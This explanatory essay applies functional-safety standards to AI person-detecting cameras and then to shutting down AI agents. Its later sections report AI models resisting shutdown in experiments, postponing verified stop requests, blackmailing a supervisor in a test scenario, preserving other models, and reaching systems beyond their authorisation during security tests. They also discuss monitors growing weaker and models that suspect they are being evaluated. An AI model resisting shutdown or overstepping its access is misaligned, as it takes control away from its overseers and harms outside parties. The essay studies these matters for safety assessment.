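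Row 5 lists AI among ways for software to cope with faults, beside error-detecting codes and graceful degradation. *AI at work* (2021) points out that Part 7 of the same standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict, correct and control faults. The drafters apparently had in mind a program that works out how to recover from a fault. The row does not mention camera models that detect people. Many readers take it more broadly, as a verdict on AI in general. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports it as advice against AI from SIL 2 upwards, and Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all.

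This helps the maker of such a camera very little, because a model inside a safety function is software and the rest of Part 3 applies to it. Lundteigen lists four properties from the standard that are hard to show for a learned model: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* adds a fifth, that people can verify and test the design. It also lists IEC 62061, the machinery version of the standard, as one of several standards that are just as strict.

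A third edition is close. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and still lists the part as in development. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for approval in June. The new Part 1 clarifies its scope by sorting software into three technology classes. The draft that the British standards body BSI released for comment covers class I, and covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440.

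A note in the same draft allows a SIL to be assigned to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A maker could therefore advertise SIL 2 hardware for a model that the standard does not cover. The claim would be true, but only of the hardware, so a buyer could not tell from it whether the camera detects people.

### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sets no requirements. The report sorts each use of AI by its role in the safety function and by how far existing standards can cover the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

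The roles run from A1 to D. The examples in this table apply them to a robot cell:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera model decides when the robot stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for early signs of a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates part of the stop program |
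| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A model slows the robot when people approach, so that it needs fewer safety stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model sorts parts on a separate computer |

Technology belongs to class I if developers can build and review it under existing standards. In class II, existing standards secure only some of the required properties, but developers can name additional methods that achieve the rest. In class III, nobody knows of such methods. At levels A1 to C, class II technology needs an "appropriate set of requirements", but according to the report, no adequate set is known for class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. The report also allows learning in service only at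 level D, so at all other levels training has to end before the system goes into use.

A single product can contain components of different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network can be class I because engineers can review them like other code. The trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

The boundary between Class II and Class III determines whether the new IEC 61508 covers a camera, but TR 5469 leaves it vague. It gives no error rate or amount of test data that would move a model from Class III to Class II, so two competent assessors could classify the same camera differently.

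Level B covers a use that may spread faster than cameras. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a robot system in which a large language model translates ISO 13849 into a formal safety condition during design. The procedure sets a distance margin of one and a half times the braking distance, extracts the requirements for self-tests, and aborts if the resulting definitions contradict one another. In operation, an ordinary program on the robot applies the condition without a language model, which makes the running system much easier to assess. But if the language model translates the standard wrongly, the result is a specification error, which was the most common primary cause in HSE's 34 incidents. An engineer still has to review the condition, because a check for contradictions will not find one that is consistent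 but wrong.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. They registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project entry, Part 1 sets requirements for the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures of three kinds of system: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions. Companies are meant to use it alongside existing safety standards. A BSI notice adds that the series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine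 learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German research project ExamAI, called the technique tables in IEC 61508 insufficient for AI, because the ways to avoid, remove and tolerate faults are so different. It considered a new set of tables for each kind of AI, again graded by SIL, but argued that this would probably not be enough, since AI systems can hardly meet SIL-type claims about effectiveness in practice. The same doubt will apply to TS 22440 if it grades its methods by SIL, since the link between techniques and failure rates is unproven even for ordinary programs.

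### No specification of "person"

Under IEC 61508, developers should trace every safety requirement from a written specification to a test. They can do this for conventional sensors because the requirements describe a measurable object rather than a person. OSHA's press rule, for example, requires a light curtain to detect objects about 32 millimetres across, which anyone can test by pushing a rod of that size through the beams. TR 5469, by contrast, gives the example of a model that must detect all pedestrians. Somebody then has to decide whether that includes a person in a wheelchair, and there is no end to such cases. In practice, the training pictures replace the specification. The model cannot learn anything missing from the pictures, and it may learn their contents imperfectly.

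The proposed substitute is a specification of the data. TR 5469 suggests starting from the hazard analysis and checking four things:

- Every hazardous situation in the analysis has matching pictures.
- The test pictures cover all reasonable variations of that situation.
- There are enough of them, and they differ enough from one another.
- The model's result stays the same under small changes that a human would consider irrelevant.

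For a robot cell, the analysis might list a worwho kneels to clear a jam. The data would then have to include images of kneeling workers from several angles, in different clothes and lighting, and partly hidden by the conveyor. Simulated images can replace scenes that are too dangerous to stage, provided that someone has shown that they resemble the real camera's images.

This gives an assessor something to trace, but its value depends on how complete the list is. If nobody thinks of a worker lying on the floor, the pictures will leave that case out, just as a programmer's specification may leave out the inching mode. A program that skips the stop block will skip it every time. The model may still recognise the worker, because it generalises from similar pictures, but an assessor can't count on that.

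German accident insurers have taken a more practical approach for vehicles and construction machines. The current version of the test principle GS-BAU-71, published by their umbrella organisation DGUV (2026), has applied since 1 February 2026. It defines a person detection system as one that distinguishes people from objects by their shape, and refers to a road-vehicle standard for pedestrian dummies. Much like the test rod for light curtains, a standard dummy for cameras makes tests repeatable and lets buyers compare products. But a light curtain that detects the rod will also detect an arm of the same thickness, because both block its beams. Detecting an upright dummy is weaker evidence that a model will detect a man bending down with a sheet of cardboard in his arms.

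### No logic to read

A reviewer can find a jump past the emergency stop block by reading an ordinary program. A neural network's code has no such line, because it performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, and the parameters encode the difference between "person" and "no person".

As a result, some familiar tests become less informative. Testers of ordinary programs measure the share of instructions that their tests have executed, because an instruction that never ran may hide a mistake. In a simple neural network, one picture of an empty floor can execute every instruction. TR 5469 accepts such measures for the code but notes that they reveal less than in ordinary software, and that testers may still cover too little of the range of possible inputs. Rules such as coding standards and restricted language subsets are useful for the libraries but very hard to apply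 to the model.

Engineers also cannot separate one protective measure from another in a machine learning model. Training images added to deal with kneeling workers influence the same parameters as images of upright workers. An ordinary program handles the guard door and the light curtain in different blocks, which a tester can check separately.

One proposal is to make models explainable. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to the result. If it highlights a yellow vest instead of the body, developers know that a worker without a vest may be at risk. TR 5469 describes such tools as helpful for audits but not sufficient, because an explanation of some layers of a network does not cover the others. Occasionally an engineer can work out the rule a model has learned and write it as an ordinary program, which the existing standards cover. This is probably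 not possible for recognising people in pictures, since models are used for that task because nobody could write the rule down.

For most cameras the assessor therefore has to judge how developers built the model: where the pictures came from, who labelled them, and whether the testers were independent of the people who trained it. IEC 61508 took the same approach to programs in the 1990s, with more experience behind it. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, states that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI and concludes that developers must fill the gap with other safety arguments. British regulators accept an argument from first principles where standards are missing, and the guidance recommends caution where the consequences could be severe.

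### Test results that hold for the data sampled

Because nobody can read the model, engineers have to rely more on testing, and the 3/T bound applies to models as it does to programs. Suppose people enter a robot's danger zone ten times an hour, and the camera alone has to stop the robot. The upper limit for SIL 1 is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which here means one missed person in a million entries. To support that figure, testers would need about three million entries without a miss.

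Staging 10,000 entries to test the system would be a large test for a small manufacturer. If it missed none, the test would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than about one entry in 3,300. At ten entries an hour, that could still mean a miss every two weeks of continuous running.

Counting pictures instead of entries into the zone makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At 30 pictures a second, one worker who crosses the zone in ten seconds produces 300 nearly identical pictures, which amount to little more than a single trial. In operation, the stream of pictures helps because a person the model misses in one picture may be detected in the next. It doesn't help if the cause of the miss persists, such as an unusual posture or a dark coat against a dark wall.

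The arithmetic also assumes that the test pictures resemble those the camera will take in service. TR 5469 calls this a key assumption and describes two ways it can fail. With data drift, the pictures change, for example because winter light falls through the hall windows or a technician fits a replacement camera with slightly different colours. With concept drift, the right answer changes even though the pictures stay the same. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges how close an operator may come to a machine. If somebody later makes the machine run faster, the old distance is no longer safe.

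Operating limits are the simplest remedy. The maker can restrict the camera to indoor use, a certain mounting height, a minimum level of lighting and a maximum machine speed, and then test thoroughly within those limits. The narrower the limits, the more a given number of tests can prove. But somebody has to enforce them, and instructions in a manual will not prevent someone from installing the camera in a dusty hall. A light meter that stops the machine when the lighting is too low would be more reliable than a written lighting limit.

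Runtime monitors are meant to catch what the limits miss. An input monitor compares each picture with the training data and stops the machine if the picture is too unfamiliar. An output monitor looks for results that make no sense, such as a person who vanishes from the middle of the floor between one picture and the next. Both are plausible, but TR 5469 describes their weaknesses. Simple limits on the input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data, because a picture has so many dimensions. The model's confidence is a poor guide, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Changes too small for a human to see can also alter the result completely.

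If a monitor is itself a learned model, it needs its own evidence, including some reason to believe that it won't fail on the same pictures as the model it checks.

### Behaviour that changes on retraining

If a model fails to detect a kneeling worker, its builder can add similar pictures and train it again. In an ordinary program, the builder can see which lines have changed and focus the tests on what they affect, but retraining may alter nearly every parameter. The new model may detect kneeling workers but miss some upright ones that the old model detected.

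TR 5469 therefore states that models in safety functions must not learn in service, because the model running on the machine has to be the one that was tested. For planned updates, the report advises developers to decide in advance which events will trigger a change and how they will respond, and to assess the effect of each change before repeating the tests. A camera that stops a machine would probably need the full set of tests after every change.

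If developers retrain a model ten times and release the version that scores best on the test pictures, the score overstates how well that version performs, because they used the test to choose it. An unbiased result requires new pictures that nobody has used for training or selection. Collecting them makes every update expensive, so a maker who knows of a rare miss may be tempted not to fix it.

### A conventional channel that can override the model

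These substitutes are all meant to provide evidence about the model. A designer can avoid needing most of that evidence by having something other than the model make the final decision. *AI at work* notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI, from 2020, offered only this approach for safety-critical functions and referred readers to classic devices such as light barriers.

Suppose a robot works in an open area with a camera and a safety-rated laser scanner. The camera model detects people four metres away and slows the robot. The scanner measures distances and cuts the power if anything comes within a metre and a half. If the model misses somebody, the robot stays at full speed until the scanner stops it, so the designer must calculate the scanner's stop distance for full speed. The model is then at usage level C, and its mistakes waste production time. The designer must also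 connect the two so that the model can slow the robot but can never override a stop from the scanner.

TR 5469 describes a related arrangement, sometimes called a safety cage, in which a conventional function sets the range within which the model may act. It warns that simple limits can be so tight that the machine just follows the limiter, making the model pointless.

The difficulty with cameras is that an override needs its own way of detecting that a person is in danger. If a scanner can do this, the camera is not needed for safety and serves only to make production smoother. If a scanner cannot, for instance because pallets and people must pass through the same opening and only people should stop the machine, the conventional channel has no signal to act on. The model is then at level A1, and the maker still needs the evidence.

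Two different models can check each other, but they offer less protection than they seem to. If developers trained both on the same pictures, both may miss the same kneeling worker, just as two controllers running the same program skip the same stop block. TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensor types. Pairing a thermal camera with an ordinary one is probably the most convincing of these options, because a dark coat that hides a worker from one camera won't necessarily hide them from the other.

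### Cameras on the market

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025), a company announcement, describes a camera sensor that uses AI to detect a person in a critical zone and stops the machine within milliseconds. It calls the sensor's certification the first in the world for a camera sensor of this kind. The certificate is for SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of the standard. SIL 1 is the only level at which the 2010 edition does not advise against AI, although the relevant entry concerns fault correction and was not written for cameras.

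A safety function that relies on this sensor reaches at most SIL 1, which corresponds to PL b or c, however good its relays are. Such a function might suit a machine that can bruise somebody or that people rarely approach, but it could not replace the light barrier on a paper guillotine, which needs PL e. A buyer would also want to know what share of people the sensor misses and which postures, clothing and lighting the tests covered. The SIL does not provide this information because, for software, it reflects only how the developers worked.

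The German camera maker LUIS obtained a certificate for its EDGE AI camera on 27 March 2025. The accident insurer for the construction industry tested the camera to GS-BAU-71 and to GS-BAU-70, a principle for assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles. With an assistance system, the driver remains responsible for stopping, so the certificate supports a much weaker claim than a SIL or PL for an automatic stop.

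A camera can reach a similar level without recognising people. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that the German sensor maker Sick has PL c certification for its safeVisionary2. This device measures the distance to each point in view by timing how long light takes to return from it. The user defines a three-dimensional protective field, and any object inside it triggers a response. The maker can test this with a rod, as with a light curtain, but a pallet in the field also stops the machine.

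Fraunhofer IKS is more cautious than Invanta. In its white paper on dependable person detection in industry, it states that technical and legal problems still keep AI out of safety-critical environments. Invanta's certificate shows that the claim is too broad for SIL 1, but the claim looks about right for SIL 2 and above. The white paper also sets out the work needed to overcome these problems, using the machine learning life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a document written for road vehicles.

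### What the European regulation demands

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive and, as adopted, applies from January 2027. Under the directive, most machine builders examined their own products. The regulation requires an outside examination for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and for machinery that contains such systems. Manufacturers cannot avoid this examination by following a harmonised standard.

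A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, carries out the assessment. It can examine a sample of the type, approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine a single machine. The manufacturer must provide a technical file with the risk assessment, the design and the test results. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, the data used, and how the system was developed, tested and validated. Self-evolving control systems must also record data on their safety decisions and keep the data for a year. The regulation sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of tests, so the notified body has to decide what error rate is acceptable and how much testing is enough. A finished TS 22440 would give it a basis for these decisions.

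The term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. If it means only models that keep learning in service, it covers the models that TR 5469 excludes from safety functions and leaves out the frozen models that TR 5469 would allow. If it also covers behaviour that evolved during training, it includes nearly every learned person detector. For cameras, the difference may be small in practice. The regulation separately lists protective devices for detecting people, and manufacturers may examine these devices themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard seems to cover learned detectors yet.

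Retraining is likely to cause more trouble. Under type examination, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change that may affect the product's conformity and get further approval for it. Retraining a model would almost always count as such a change, so a manufacturer who wanted to release an improved model every month would need an approval every month.

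## What AI developers could show about stopping an AI system

A person-detecting camera has to stop a machine, but sometimes the AI system itself may have to be stopped. A developer who promises that people can turn it off may mean that the operators' ordinary software and power controls can halt the system whatever it is doing, or that the learned model will not resist when told to stop.

In an AI agent that repairs software, for example, the model produces only text. An ordinary program, usually called the harness, reads the commands in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model. An operator can end the harness, cancel the passwords and keys it uses, or cut the power to the computers that run the model, and none of these steps depends on the model's output. An operator can also send the model a message telling it to stop, but whether the agent stops then depends on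 the model's next output, so the stop function includes the learned part of the system.

### Halting the system from outside

Engineers could assess the first claim much as they assess a safety PLC, because the stop path contains only conventional programs and switches. They would begin with a specification, which might require that within ten seconds of an authorised operator's command, every running copy of the agent stops issuing commands and its keys stop working, and that no copy restarts until somebody deliberately releases it. The last condition comes directly from the emergency stop standard.

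Choosing the safe state takes more thought. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in neither the old location nor the new one. The operator may then prefer something like a category 1 stop, in which the harness finishes or undoes the current step within a time limit and then shuts down. Pausing an agent while its process and keys stay active is closer to category 2, which ISO does not allow for emergency stops.

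To tolerate a single fault, the developer needs a second path, such as a separate service that cancels the keys if the harness does not confirm that it has ended. If both paths depend on one administrator's account, losing that account disables both. An assessor would therefore look for shared causes of failure, as with a relay and a PLC wired to the same button. Cutting the power is the simplest backup because nobody has to prove anything about the software. NFPA's electromechanical cut-off had the same advantage. But cutting the power works only on computers whose power the operator controls.

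Developers could also measure how often the stop fails. About 300 drills without a failure would support a claim that it fails on fewer than one demand in 100, and would take ten months at one drill a day. The drills would have to include difficult conditions, such as a heavily loaded system or a network fault.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot change the stop path. Machine builders have a similar rule that ordinary programs must never overwrite a safety signal. The rule is harder to keep with agents that write code, since an agent may edit the stop program during its normal work. *Risk Report* (August 2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists blocking measures that include reviews of proposed code changes and sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off computing environment.

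### Somebody has to notice

A press operator can see a hand in the die and hit the stop button, but an AI agent's operator may not have such a visible sign of danger.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Even a perfect off switch would have made no difference during those months, because Anthropic did not know there was a reason to use it.

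Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic also developed the models under review, so Claude may share their blind spots.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do such harm, so this is not a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. These were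 difficult conditions, but the result shows how much an operating record depends on what the systems were doing during the period it covers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned toward convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming them, restricted internet access, redesigned the tests and added real-time monitoring.

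Real-time monitoring alerts somebody in time to press the stop button. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's own testing that many of the properties such monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer could therefore have excellent evidence that the stop works once triggered but much weaker evidence that anybody will trigger it.

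### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Researchers have mostly tested the second claim by interrupting a model in the middle of a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, calling a script to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next call would start a second script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

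Instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

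One developer, Google DeepMind, replied with *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which examines the reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in a test environment where others had reported resistance to shutdown. The team concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. Thorstad adds that it also vanished in three leading models when the team told them they had to shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That explanation would be unlikely to reassure a model that wanted to survive.

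The reply is fairly convincing about motive, but motive matters less for a stop function. If a program ignores a stop command because its instructions conflict, the fault is a specification error, like the one in the chemical reactor's program. The remedy also works only if someone wrote the right instruction into the prompt before the emergency.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the experiment. It involved only one task, in which continuing to work harmed nobody. Most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions removed much of the rest. The strongest objection seems to be the reliance on a single task. The concentration of resistance in one model is less reassuring, because anyone who has to stop that model still faces the problem.

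### Sixty-three thousand requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used far more varied tasks. Their tests work like this:

1. A controller takes a recording of an agent at work and cuts it off at a chosen point.
2. It inserts a request to stop, such as a direct order, a notice that the task has been cancelled, or a warning that the budget has nearly run out.
3. The model can stop, postpone or refuse. It can also first ask the controller to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether it came from the trusted operator.
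4. A postponement, a refusal or any further work on the task counts as non-compliance.

The 63,000 tests covered every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten cutting points. A third of the 150 came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, and a third from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rest were SWE-chat recordings of developers working with an AI assistant.

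The researchers had also run both benchmarks without the signature check, with 300 requests per model on each benchmark. In a separate test, they hid 32 unauthorised stop requests per model in the data the agents were reading. The correct response was to carry on.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Terminal-Bench, without it | SWE-chat, with signature check | Stopped by unauthorised request |
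|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

The percentages in the table are rates of non-compliance. On SWE-bench Verified they were lower, at most 3.6 per cent with the signature check.

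With the check available, most of these rates are far below those of the maths experiment, though the two set-ups differ too much to compare directly. Without the check, a model must respond without verifying that the request is genuine. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the unauthorised ones, while Qwen ignored every unauthorised request and nearly half the genuine ones. An emergency stop button needs no such check, because anybody may press it and a false stop usually causes only lost production.

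The controller sometimes did not comply even when it knew the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses (about 175 cases, calculated from the published rates) came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Kimi once verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "complete and unsubmitted".

Nearly a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses are less alarming than they look, because the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. A machine inspector would still fail a controller that registered the button press but sent the wrong signal. On the benchmarks, most non-compliant models kept issuing commands, so an operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed them.

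The rates also depended on when the request arrived. Qwen ignored 21.6 per cent of requests near the start of the Terminal-Bench recordings and 2.9 per cent near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. The kind of request mattered too. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to obey 18.2 per cent of the plainest requests, which just told it to stop now. A single failure rate for a model therefore means little unless the tests match when and how operators will stop it in practice.

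Biyani and colleagues name several limits of their tests. All the tasks involved software, and the models were pursuing goals from their instructions, not unwanted ones acquired in training. The researchers blocked task commands, so a reply agreeing to terminate does not show that a process has ended for good. The tests begin only after someone sends a request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score perfectly.

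Other experiments suggest that this last gap matters. Thorstad recounts a fictional scenario from Anthropic's 2025 tests in which Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models also acted to preserve other models, more often when they had information that others were present. The researchers suggested, according to the magazine, that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, but this is hard to test from behaviour alone.

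### A thousand clean trials

If a developer runs 1,000 shutdown trials and the model complies every time, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, by the usual bound of three divided by the number of trials. That would fall in the SIL 2 range on IEC 61508's scale for rarely used safety functions, which seems respectable for a learned model.

Four of the models in the table did better still, with no failures in 3,000 SWE-chat tests each. The tests came from 50 recorded sessions, each interrupted 60 times. If the interruptions were all independent, these results would bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent, where SIL 3 begins. If all 60 interruptions of a session tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only about 50 trials, and the bound rises to 6 per cent. The appropriate bound lies somewhere in between.

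The larger difficulty is that the trials may not resemble real demands. A test rig can press an emergency stop button 41,000 times, and the contactor responds the same way whether or not anyone is in danger. A language model, however, can take into account that it may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

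If the same share applied to the 1,000 clean trials, the model would have been free of that suspicion in only 40 of them. Forty clean trials put an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the failure rate, more than twenty times the original bound. This reading is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it, and may behave the same way regardless. The trials may also be representative if the model has the same suspicion just as often in real work. A developer would need evidence from outside the trials to show that either is true.

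Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by using real conversations from SWE-chat. Two other models scored how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, from 0 to 1. The benchmark tests scored 0.95 and 0.98, while the SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, about the same as a sample of genuine use (0.81). This is encouraging, although the models that gave the scores were not the ones being tested. However, the SWE-chat recordings had scored only 0.43 before the shutdown exchange, so the request to stop made them look like tests. A genuine order to stop might also make a model suspect that it is being tested.

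A test record also stops applying once the model is retrained, because retraining can easily change how the model responds to being stopped. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events, with up to eight exchanges in each. The models behaved the same way there, arguing that context and unfinished work would be lost. No developer would train this in on purpose, but an update meant to make an agent more persistent might push it in the same direction.

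### What METR could see

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI companies' models, comes closest to the role of a test house. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". This risk covers more than shutdown, but it includes models that resist being stopped.

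*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this claim for METR. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers examined the maker's argument, which was only the first stage in a German test house, and nobody then inserted faults to see whether the safeguards worked.

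Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

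Judging an AI system safe because it is too weak to do serious harm is like passing a press because its motor is too weak to crush a hand. The judgment may be correct, but it no longer holds once someone fits a stronger motor, and AI developers make their systems more capable several times a year.

METR has had better access on other questions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and expected the company to revise the public text as a result, so a review can change what a developer claims.

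METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

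*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor could not work on those terms. OSHA's press rule required independent validators and there were none, whereas AI developers have a willing evaluator whose independence is open to doubt. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it does not approve everything automatically, but they do not give it the power to withhold approval.

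### The machinery evidence, item by item

The machinery cases turned on eight kinds of evidence. The table lists what a developer could supply for each now.

| Evidence | In the machinery cases | For the operators' controls | For the model's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified stop function | The emergency stop overrides every other function and latches | A written rule on who can stop which agents, and how fast | A defined "stop" reply to six kinds of request, as in the tests by Biyani and colleagues |
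| Defined safe state | Power off, at once or after braking | Commands blocked, keys cancelled, process ended | Only a reply agreeing to stop, which Biyani and colleagues distinguish from a lasting shutdown |
| Single-fault tolerance | A second contactor, with checks | Two separate stop paths, each drilled | A monitor as second channel, though Taylor and colleagues find monitoring getting harder |
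| Failure rate | 0.088 dangerous failures per million hours for one relay circuit | Results of repeated drills | Non-compliance from 0 to 11.7% with a signature check, from Biyani and colleagues |
| Development record | Techniques and documents under IEC 61508 | The same records, since the program is conventional | An argument about the training processes, as in the report by Anthropic |
| Operating record | Versions, hours and faults | Logs of real stops, and of incidents that nobody stopped in time | Searches for incidents, such as the 481 million transcripts scanned by Anthropic |
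| Independent assessment | Type examination or listing | Examination by a functional-safety assessor | A review of the developer's argument, as by Jurkovic and colleagues |
| Control of changes | Compare versions, then repeat the checks | The same procedure | A cut-off date for the models covered, as Anthropic sets, and new tests after each retraining |

The third column describes work that any competent safety engineer could begin tomorrow.

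The last column has an entry in every row, but the entries are weaker than the side-by-side layout suggests. On the development record, for example, Anthropic's report argues that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden and pervasive misalignment. An assessor can check whether a safety PLC's programmers followed the listed techniques, but there is no agreed list for training a model to accept being stopped.

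Change control also has a practical weakness. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not shutdown, but it is the kind of hidden fault in the protection that Wagner warned about.

### What stop mandates ask for as proof

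Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system and keeps technical documentation, including test reports. The article sets no maximum failure rate for the stop function and does not require a second channel. It is unclear from the wording whether a message that works only if the model follows it would count as a similar procedure.

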